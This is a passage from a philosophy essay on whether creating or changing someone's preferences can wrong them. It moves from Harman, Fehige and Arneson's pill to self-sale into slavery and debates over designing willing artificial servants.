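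Harman thinks the later gladness is entirely reasonable. The young mother can admit that things would have gone much better if she had waited, yet not wish that she had, because she loves the child she has. But it would be a mistake to infer that she should have had the same preference at fourteen, when she had no child to love and so lacked the reason for it.

The inference relies on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. On this principle, a person should have a preference now if she reasonably expects that she will later have it reasonably, without being worse informed or a worse judge. A parallel principle for beliefs is more plausible. When we form beliefs, our aim is always truth, so a better-informed later self is a kind of expert on the same question. We have no such fixed aim in forming preferences, since what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom we love,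 and that changes. This gives some support to Hanson's distinction between beliefs and values.

Such changes can also have sources other than love. Harman borrows an example from Parfit in which you wake up on Sunday unable to remember whether you had a very painful operation on Saturday or are about to have a less painful one today. You would hope you had already had the more painful one, because it would be over. Yet on Thursday, when both were still in the future, you would have chosen the less painful one. If both attitudes are reasonable, what it is reasonable to want can change even though you have learned nothing new about which operation is worse.

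Harman still considers later gladness evidence, and usually good evidence, because people are mostly glad of choices that turned out well. It isn't good evidence when the gladness would come from an attachment that the choice creates, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. She applies this to someone considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being lazy and likes challenging authority, but he knows that service would make him tough and respectful, and that he would come to value those traits. Harman accepts that his argument for joining may look sound, but thinks it fails for the same reason as the young mother's. Fogel could have predicted with equal confidence that he would be glad if he became a businessman and glad if he remained a radical, and neither prediction should have influenced his choice.

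The philosopher Caspar Hare pressed Harman on a simpler diagnosis, that people can't justify a choice by appealing to a preference they will have only if they make it. Harman replies that this may not cover every case, because someone might know that she will prefer to have refrained from an act whether or not she performs it. That preference doesn't depend on her choice, but it could still be a bad guide. Harman isn't sure such cases exist. The woman who would rate her second life at 6 and still prefer the first seems to be an example, if Bykvist is right about what is better for her. She will prefer to have chosen the first life whichever one she leads, but she would be better off choosing the second.

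None of this gives a later self a complaint. The grown-up child of the fourteen-year-old and the contented soldier may both have good reason to be glad. But their gladness doesn't show the person deciding that she would be right to bring them about.

### Whether a new preference is worth having

Ines's choice would look different if satisfying a new preference added nothing to the value of her life. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) assumes that a world is as good or bad as the satisfaction and frustration of the preferences in it. He argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference, a view he calls antifrustrationism. Since a frustrated preference is worse than a satisfied one, it is also worse than no preference at all. If a satisfied preference scores 0, a frustrated one scores less than 0, so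 new preferences can never raise the total by being satisfied.

An example of Parfit's makes Fehige's view attractive. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. You will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, which you will satisfy at once. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful. Suppose, with invented figures, that each morning's desire has a strength of 10, that you live for another 10,000 mornings, and that your dislike of being an addict has a strength of 500. If satisfied desires add value, the addiction is worth 100,000 − 500 = 99,500 to you. On Fehige's view they add nothing, so it is worth −500, which is much closer to what most people would say.

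On this view, the satisfied preferences that Zinke's machine creates would do nobody any good. The machine also deletes unsatisfied preferences, which might do some good. If a woman wants to be a doctor and no medical school will admit her, it would be better, other things being equal, if she had never wanted it. Whether it would also be better for her to lose the wish now depends on whether it still counts as frustrated after she has lost it. Macintosh's account of satisfaction would suggest that it does.

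The main difficulty is that most preferences lead to some disappointment. Suppose the pianist satisfies a thousand musical wishes but never masters a certain sonata she wanted to play. If a satisfied wish is worth nothing, her love of music has left her slightly worse off than if she had never cared for it. By the same reasoning, a world in which everyone is happy but stubs a toe once in a lifetime would be worse than an empty one. One can reply that music also serves preferences the pianist would have had anyway, such as wanting company and not wanting to be bored. That is often true and may explain much of what people gain from a hobby, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it, since she would probably say that the music itself was also a gain.

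### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a more drastic change. He is married to Sam, has close family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Somebody offers him a pill that will remove all these attachments and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He will satisfy his new desires so fully that his life as a whole will contain more satisfaction than if he refused. In a gentler version, the pill makes him abandon Sam and his friends and spend all day reading about science. He would have been very happy without it, and he doesn't want to take it.

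If more satisfaction over a lifetime is always better for a person, the pill is better for Arneson. John Rawls objected that people who reasoned this way would be "bare persons", ready to drop any loyalty for a life with a higher score. Brian Barry answered that this follows only if one values having as many satisfied desires as possible. One can instead value satisfying the desires people have, but see no value in creating new desires and satisfying them. Philosophers now call this a preference-affecting view, by analogy with Jan Narveson's idea that we should favor making people happy but be neutral about making happy people.

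The case for applying such a view to the pill begins with who would lose by each decision. Arneson would frustrate his present wishes for his marriage and his work by taking it, but he would neglect nobody's wishes by refusing, because the man who wanted the sermons or the science articles would never exist. The philosopher Dale Dorsey gives a less extreme example, in which Faith, an Air Force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and is about to take the last tests, which she would pass. She could instead take a pill that would make her content to stay on the ground. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut.

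An obvious objection is that people can be wrong about what is good for them, because they overlook consequences and often give too little weight to how they will feel later. Perhaps Arneson is only being unfair to his future self, like Parfit's smoking boy. But the boy will suffer at sixty-five if he smokes, and he will want not to have cancer whether he smokes or not. Arneson will have the science reader's enthusiasm only if he takes the pill. If he doesn't take it, he will have no such wish later, so he isn't failing to consider one now.

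One could also grant that the pill would be better for Arneson and object only to forcing it on him. Perhaps people have a right against such treatment, or perhaps society works badly when people can't trust one another. Both may be good reasons not to force him, but neither captures the objection of someone who thinks the pill would be bad for him. If the pill would benefit him, the right would protect him from a benefit. And if he is about to swallow it by accident, nobody is violating his rights, yet a friend would surely want to stop him for his own sake.

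That reply also counts against saying that his two lives are too different to compare. Arneson pointed out that if neither life is better for him than the other, we should be neither glad nor sorry for a friend who took such a pill by accident.

Others think the pill is bad because it would partly replace Arneson with somebody else. The more it changes what he values, the less the happy reader of science articles is him, and the less he gains from that reader's happiness. This fits Parfit's account of connectedness and may explain much in a case as extreme as Arneson's. It explains less if a pill removes only his love for Sam and leaves his memory, intelligence and temperament alone. People fall out of love without becoming different people, yet he would still have strong reason to refuse that pill.

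Preference-affecting views have more trouble with changes that seem good. Parents help their children develop new interests, and most people are better off for not having married the first person they loved. The usual reply is that these changes serve wishes people already have or will have in any event, including the wish for their lives to go well. A child may also already be disposed to enjoy the violin, even if nobody knows it yet, so that lessons uncover a preference more than they create one. This works for the violin, but if Arneson's brain is such that he would love reading science all day, someone could say that the pill only uncovers a preference too. To resist that conclusion, a defender of these views must distinguish what a person is already disposed to enjoy from what someone could make him enjoy, and the difference is one of degree.

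It also matters which preferences such a view counts. If it counts only those that exist now, it leaves out next year's toothache. If it counts those that will exist whatever one does, it covers the toothache but leaves out the misery of a self who exists only because of the choice. Suppose Arneson could take a different pill that would make him crave something he could never have. The craving would depend on his choice, so it wouldn't count, even though it is an excellent reason not to take the pill. A view that counts the preferences of whoever will actually exist avoids that mistake, but it faces Bykvist's objection about the fiddler, because its answer can change with what one does.

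Many people will therefore want to say that a new preference gives us a reason not to create it if it would be frustrated, but no reason to create it if it would be satisfied. Philosophers have long discussed a similar asymmetry about having children, in which the prospect of a miserable life is a moral reason not to create it, but the prospect of a happy life is no moral reason to create it. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Philip Li argues that prudence has an analogous asymmetry and that we should try to explain such asymmetries together. If they share an explanation, the preference-affecting answer to the pill would look less like a rule made up for one odd case.

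One compromise lets new preferences count but requires a large gain before they can outweigh old ones. On this view, Arneson shouldn't leave Sam for slightly more satisfaction, though perhaps he should for an enormous amount. Strict defenders of preference-affecting views reject this because it still implies that Arneson should take a strong enough pill, even though he would not want it. Much the same objection applies to Pettigrew's weighted average.

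### What each view permits

The table shows what these views imply for Ines, assuming she wants to live in the village at forty and doesn't want that wish to change. As before, whoever she becomes will get the life she then prefers, and nobody else is affected. "No" means that another option ranks higher on that view, which doesn't imply that she would wrong anybody. The column on causing a change assumes that she would otherwise have kept preferring the village. If Ines were tired of village life and wanted to want the city, as the smoker wanted to stop wanting cigarettes, several answers in that column would become "yes".

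| Whose preferences count | Causing a change | Preventing one | Allowing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has now or will have whatever she does | No | Yes | No |
| Those of whoever will actually exist | Only if the later wish for the city would outweigh her present wish | Yes | Only if the later wish for the city would outweigh her present wish |
| Those of both possible later selves equally, with no extra say for the present one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
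| Those of the self who will come by default | No | No | Yes |
| Those of each possible self about her own life, extending Bykvist | If she would favor the city at least as much | If she would favor the village at least as much | If she would favor the city at least as much |
| All that ever exist, but with no credit for satisfied ones, as Fehige holds | No | Yes | No |
| Present ones first, though a large enough gain can outweigh them | Only for a large gain | Unless the change would bring a large gain | Only for a large gain |

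## What the case of the willing slave shows

A slave owner who made his slaves content would both own them and mold them. Owning them would let him direct their work, sell them and have them hunted down if they ran away. Molding them would mean giving them the preferences that suited him. Either can happen without the other. Most slaves have presumably hated slavery, and their owners relied on force. A cult leader may mold followers who can legally leave whenever they like. The 2009 exchange left open whether molding is part of what makes slavery bad. To find out, we need cases in which someone molds a person without owning her.

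A present self can't own a future self in any ordinary way. Owners give orders and punish disobedience, but the earlier self is gone by the time the later one acts, and Schelling complained that American courts won't enforce the orders an earlier self leaves behind. A present self can, however, sell its future self, as an owner could. A man who sells himself into slavery hands his later self to a buyer, who will be there to give orders. Shaping the later self's preferences requires neither a buyer nor a court.

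### Selling a later self

John Stuart Mill was reluctant to interfere with people for their own good. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that if a bridge is merely risky, we should warn a man and let him decide whether to cross. But he also thought no court should enforce a contract in which a man sells himself as a slave. Sneddon (2001) quotes his argument in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*. Mill argued that we normally leave a man alone out of respect for his liberty, and that if he chooses something, this is evidence that he finds it desirable or at least bearable. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act. After that, his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he can't leave. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free".

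That last remark is the weaker part of the argument, since people are free to do many things that end a freedom, such as selling their only house. The point about evidence is better, because an employee who could resign and doesn't gives us some new reason each day to think the job is tolerable, while a slave's staying is no such evidence because the slave cannot leave.

Mill's argument clearly applies only to a commitment that is both total and permanent, so it supports fewer limits on self-binding than one might expect. Toby Ord can break his pledge to give to charity, so as long as he keeps it, he shows that he can live with it. A man who asked a weight-loss clinic to hold him for a month would get his liberty back afterwards. Parfit's Russian heir might never recover his estates, but he could still choose his work, his friends and his opinions. Mill did think his reasons applied much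 more widely, though he didn't say where they stopped applying.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed that we may interfere with someone for her own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for her. He thought this principle would justify laws about seat belts and motorcycle helmets. But it could just as easily support self-binding as limit it. A smoker who locks up her cigarettes loses an option today but may gain years of options that cancer would have taken away. By the same reasoning, the state could lock up her cigarettes for her. Richard Doerflinger used a similar argument against assisted suicide, because death ends all freedom. Many people who agree with Mill about slavery would not accept that argument.

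Sneddon thinks all three writers picked the wrong value. Freedom matters because it serves autonomy, a word people use for two things. Shallow autonomy is acting on desires one wants to have. Deep autonomy, or self-rule, is working out which desires are worth having and what kind of life is worth living. A patient who leaves every decision to her doctor gives up some shallow autonomy, perhaps for the sake of the life she has planned. A man who sells himself into slavery may make a shallowly autonomous choice, but he tries to give up the right to rule himself.

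Sneddon denies that the seller can give up the right to run his own life. People have this right because they can reflect on their lives, and signing a contract doesn't remove that ability. The seller still has everything that entitles other people to run their own lives, so anyone who treats him as property treats equals unequally. Sneddon concludes that the seller does himself an injustice.

This argument seems to skip a step. A woman who lends her car for a week gives up a claim to drive it, although her abilities haven't changed. Sneddon has to show that the right to self-rule depends on the ability alone and that no agreement can affect it. He may be right, but then his argument can't explain what is wrong when a man takes a drug that destroys his ability to reflect and goes to live as a servant, because the basis of the right is gone. The argument therefore works best against owning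 people who could still run their own lives, and it is least able to explain what is wrong with the most thorough molding.

Mill has a similar difficulty. He allowed that we may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because liberty consists in "doing what one desires" and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. By that definition, a slave whose owner has taught him to love his orders is at liberty whenever he obeys them.

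### Persons made to want to serve

Molding is easiest to separate from ownership in beings that someone makes from scratch. Philosophers who discuss such cases mostly write about artificial persons, meaning machines or engineered organisms that would matter morally as much as human beings do. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, argues that it is morally permissible to build artificial persons who want to do work that humans dislike. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry intensely rewarding and arrives at your home hoping to do laundry.

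Petersen agrees that slavery is wrong for any person, whatever they are made of. But he thinks slavery requires making someone work against their will, and the robot wants to work. He is also inclined to think that nobody can own a person. A family might pay to have the robot made, as people pay an obstetrician, but if the robot lost interest in laundry, it could leave, and making it stay would be slavery.

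The usual objection is that the same reasoning would let us engineer humans to serve, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state breeds and conditions for menial work. Petersen feels that this would be wrong, but he thinks few ethical views can explain why, and that the explanations they do offer don't apply to robots. Kant's followers object to treating a person merely as a means. But if a robot can set its own ends, we respect those ends by letting it do the laundry, and if it can't, using it is no more wrong than using a washing machine. Aristotle's followers may say that engineers would divert humans from their natural function, but a robot's only function is the one its designer gives it.

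The objection Petersen takes most seriously is that such a life is a poor one. Mill said it was better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and a person who cares only for laundry sounds like the satisfied fool. Petersen replies that the maker has added a contented person to the world, not turned a Socrates into a fool. If adding a modest but happy life made the world worse, he argues, then the birth of every dolphin would make it worse too. He admits that this reasoning leads toward what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one.

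In a later essay, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines that in the distant future natural selection produces people who like nothing more than making others happy. It would not be wrong to give birth to such a person, and few of us would say that she lacked autonomy. Petersen also imagines a machine that can make a person to almost any specification, so it could make an exact duplicate of her today. If the naturally evolved woman is free, Petersen argues, her duplicate must be free too.

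The duplicate would have the same abilities, but that doesn't show that nobody has wronged her, because two people can have identical scars when one fell off a bicycle and the other was stabbed. To argue that nobody is wronged, Petersen relies on the non-identity problem, since the servant did not exist before it had its desires. He also says he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is something "ethically fishy" about the whole idea, but he gives that feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to those unlike themselves have often been wrong.

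Petersen says it is uncontroversially wrong to give servile desires to someone who already exists and would have objected. This limit on his defense may also apply to training artificial people. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, notes that developers might be brainwashing an artificial person if they changed its desires during training. He credits the point to a comment by Wei Dai, whose post had started the 2009 exchange.

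### What the servant could complain of

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski thinks the maker of a willing servant acts wrongly even if the servant has no complaint. He concedes that willing servants might benefit everyone overall, and that on some accounts they could be fully autonomous. According to the summary in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025), he objects that their makers would show the vice of manipulativeness, which is being too ready to arrange what other people will do. A designer who gives a person an overwhelming wish to serve assumes that it is up to her what that person does with his life. Chomanski thinks it would be manipulative even to build someone who would choose service 80 percent of the time, though he admits that any cutoff may be arbitrary.

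People can have something like this vice toward themselves. A young man who can't bear the thought of ever disagreeing with his present opinions is too eager to control what he will think, and we can criticize him for it without supposing that he has a victim. But most people who find the willing servant disturbing feel sorry for the servant as well as thinking less of the designer.

Bales tries to explain what the servant has lost, and he makes the case as hard for himself as he can. His servants are about as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They have always wanted to serve and have no desires unrelated to service. These stipulations rule out ownership and force, leaving only the shaping of the servants' desires.

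Bales argues that the servants still lack autonomy, for two reasons. First, all the desires of a servant of this kind derive from someone else's, so it hardly governs itself. It wants to vacuum because some human wants a clean room, and wants to cook because some human wants to eat. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. But the wife still has some wishes of her own, which the servant never had. Second, the maker chose the servant's desires to suit the maker, and Bales thinks this would impair the servant's autonomy whatever the desires were. The laundry robot wants clean clothes for their own sake and not because a human wants them, so only the second reason clearly applies to it.

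Bales borrows a story from Alfred Mele to show that origins matter. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed and thriving in her own way until the dean hypnotizes her into being just like Ann. The two women now think alike, but only Beth's autonomy has suffered. This is a good answer to Petersen's argument about duplicates, since it shows that two people with the same psychology can have different complaints. But the dean overrode Beth's existing way of life, and Petersen already condemns overriding people's desires. The story doesn't show that origins matter for someone who had no earlier desires to override.

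Bales answers the non-identity argument with two further examples. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier, may wrong her even though she ends up no worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. They act wrongly, even if the child's life is better than none. Bales explains this with Doran Smolkin's principle that creating people wrongs them if it gives them lives without some central good they need to flourish, and autonomy is one such good.

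Kavka's case shows that a person can complain of an act without which she would never have existed. The child's complaint, though, is about being someone's property. Nobody shaped its preferences, and it may hate every day of its life. To extend the complaint to a servant who loves its work and can leave, one must already accept that created preferences can deprive a person of autonomy as slavery does.

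Schwitzgebel's example of a willing servant is Klara, from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a machine that a company made to be a girl's devoted friend. Klara is intelligent, kind and happy, and would gladly die to make the girl's life slightly better. Schwitzgebel thinks the fault is that she lacks self-respect, because she doesn't see that she matters as much as the girl does. He asks us to imagine that Klara came to recognize this and nothing else changed. He expects us to find that an improvement, though he allows that people who don't share the intuition have no reason to accept the argument.

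He has another argument that relies less on Klara. Nearly everyone agrees that we should recognize the worth of other people. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then notice that one of them is you. It would be strange to decide that this passenger alone deserved no respect.

Self-respect is compatible with serving others. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a sixty-year-old who has cleaned the student cafeteria at his university since graduating in the 1980s. Cam likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle in the desert at weekends. He wouldn't hand over the motorcycle just because someone else wanted it, and a robot like Cam would quit if its job became intolerable. A soldier may admirably give his life to save a child, but Schwitzgebel thinks it would be a mistake for the soldier to give his life to save the child's left hand.

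This argument is persuasive about Klara, but it counts against servility more than against created preferences. A robot that adored laundry and also insisted on fair treatment would seem to have all the self-respect that Cam has. Schwitzgebel's earlier work with Mara Garza bears more directly on molding. They called for a long period of development in which an artificial person could explore its values and reject the ones its makers preferred. A person who still loved laundry after that would have a much weaker complaint against her makers.

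### A woman who makes herself servile

If Fogel had conditioned himself to stay a radical, one could defend him by saying that the conditioning made the old radical who he was. This is even more true of a willing servant, who would not have existed without being molded, whereas Fogel would have existed either way. Anyone who defends Fogel this way must therefore accept that the servant has no complaint, as Petersen does. On his view, molding wrongs only someone who already existed and didn't want it, so neither Fogel nor the maker of the laundry robot wrongs anyone.

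People who think the servant has a complaint need another difference between the two cases. They might point to the purposes the change serves, whether anyone can reverse it, or whether an earlier self agreed to it. It helps to test these differences on someone who resembles both Fogel and the servant.

At twenty-five, Marta is a lawyer with many friends and firm opinions. She marries and decides to become as devoted as the wife in Hill's example. Nobody has pressed her to, and her husband finds the plan slightly embarrassing. She practices asking him what he would like before she decides anything, drops the friends who object, and has a hypnotist remove her remaining ambition. By forty she wants only what her husband wants. She is happy and will never leave, though she could at any time.

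| | Whose purposes the change serves | Whether it can be reversed | Whether an earlier self agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The smoker who quits** | Her own | Yes, all too easily | Yes |
| **Fogel, conditioned to stay a radical** | The young radical's, which the old one shares | Probably not | Yes |
| **Marta** | Her own when she began, and now her husband's | Only if she came to want to | Yes |
| **The willing servant** | Its maker's | Only if it came to want to | There was no earlier self |

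We can distinguish the smoker from the servant by whose purposes are served, but this could refer to the purpose of the training or to the purposes the person serves afterward. Marta trained herself for a purpose of her own, as a woman who takes up the piano does. But like the servant, she now serves someone else's purposes, and this is probably what bothers most people about her. Serving someone else can't be the whole trouble, since Cam and every good nurse do that, but Marta has no purpose that doesn't begin with her husband. The old Fogel would have a purpose of his own, because he would care about the workers themselves and not about what his younger self had wanted him to care about.

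So Bales's objection to derivative desires applies to Marta but not to Fogel. His objection to desires that a maker chose to suit the maker could apply more widely. The old Fogel would have his convictions because they suited the young Fogel, and the pianist loves music at fifty because it suited her at thirty to learn. If a later self counts as another person, both of them have lost autonomy in the same way as the laundry robot. That is very hard to believe about the pianist, so someone who accepts this objection has good reason to say that she and her younger self are one agent.

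Reversibility matters to Mill's argument because a person who can leave and doesn't gives us evidence that her life suits her. But being allowed to reverse a change is not enough, because the person also needs a real chance of coming to want something else. Marta and the servant can both leave, but without that chance their staying, like Siavash's gratitude after hypnosis, isn't evidence that their lives suit them. Petersen thinks a servant might reason itself out of its desires, as Gandhi reasoned himself out of eating, though this could be as hard for the servant as it is for us. Bales's servants have no contrary desires to start from, so in practice they would never do so.

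But many harmless changes are permanent. The smoker would be delighted to lose her craving permanently, and a father who could never stop loving his children has no reason to complain. Permanence seems to make a change worse only if something was already wrong with it. It also leaves less chance of correcting a mistake, which is a good reason for Marta to go slowly and keep some friends who disagree with her.

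That leaves consent, the clearest difference between Marta and the servant. Marta knew what she was doing and chose it, but the servant couldn't be asked because the servant didn't yet exist. This difference fits Mele's account, on which, Bales notes, a desire a person can't shed may still be her own if she acquired it by exercising control over her own mind. Marta acquired hers that way, unless using a hypnotist rules that out, and we have already allowed the smoker to use one.

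If consent is enough, Marta has wronged nobody. Schwitzgebel would still object, since he considers a lack of self-respect a flaw whether inborn or learned. He thinks even Klara fails in her duties to herself, but he blames her makers rather than her. Marta made herself this way, though. One can agree that she has thrown away something valuable without concluding that, at forty and content, she has a claim against the lawyer she was at twenty-five.

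Consent also has to come from someone entitled to give it. If the woman of forty is as distinct from the lawyer as a friend would be, the lawyer can't consent for her, just as Shireen couldn't have consented for Siavash to go to the hypnotist. The older Marta would then be much like the servant, because someone else chose her desires without asking her. People who think of future selves this way can't use an earlier self's consent to excuse Marta, or even the smoker. They have to judge each change by what it did to the later self. They can say that the smoker's later self gained her health, while Marta's lost any life of her own.

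Consent also doesn't settle the matter if the maker arranged for it. Suppose a company makes a person who is free, curious and independent until she is twenty-five, except that it has given her a strong wish to become servile at that age. She then does everything that Marta did, with the same enthusiasm. Her earlier self agreed, but this hardly seems better than making her servile at the start, because the company also produced the agreement. A family or a church can do something similar by raising a girl to believe that a good wife has no wishes, and leaving her to make herself into one.

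But outside causes alone can't invalidate Marta's consent, or nobody's consent would count. The difference seems to be that nobody gave her an admiration for devoted wives in order to get a servant, and that for some years she had friends, a profession and other ambitions that could have led her to reconsider it. Schwitzgebel and Garza wanted artificial persons to have roughly this kind of opportunity to reconsider. The opportunity comes in degrees, and many actual women who have deferred to their husbands had much less of it than Marta.

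Her husband acquires no rights from her training. She can still reflect on her life, so on Sneddon's argument she still has the right to run it. If she wanted to practice law again, he couldn't hold her to the preferences she had trained herself to have. While she still defers to him, he can't treat her agreement as permission for whatever he likes, because she would agree to anything. He probably has to look after her interests himself, since she has stopped doing so.
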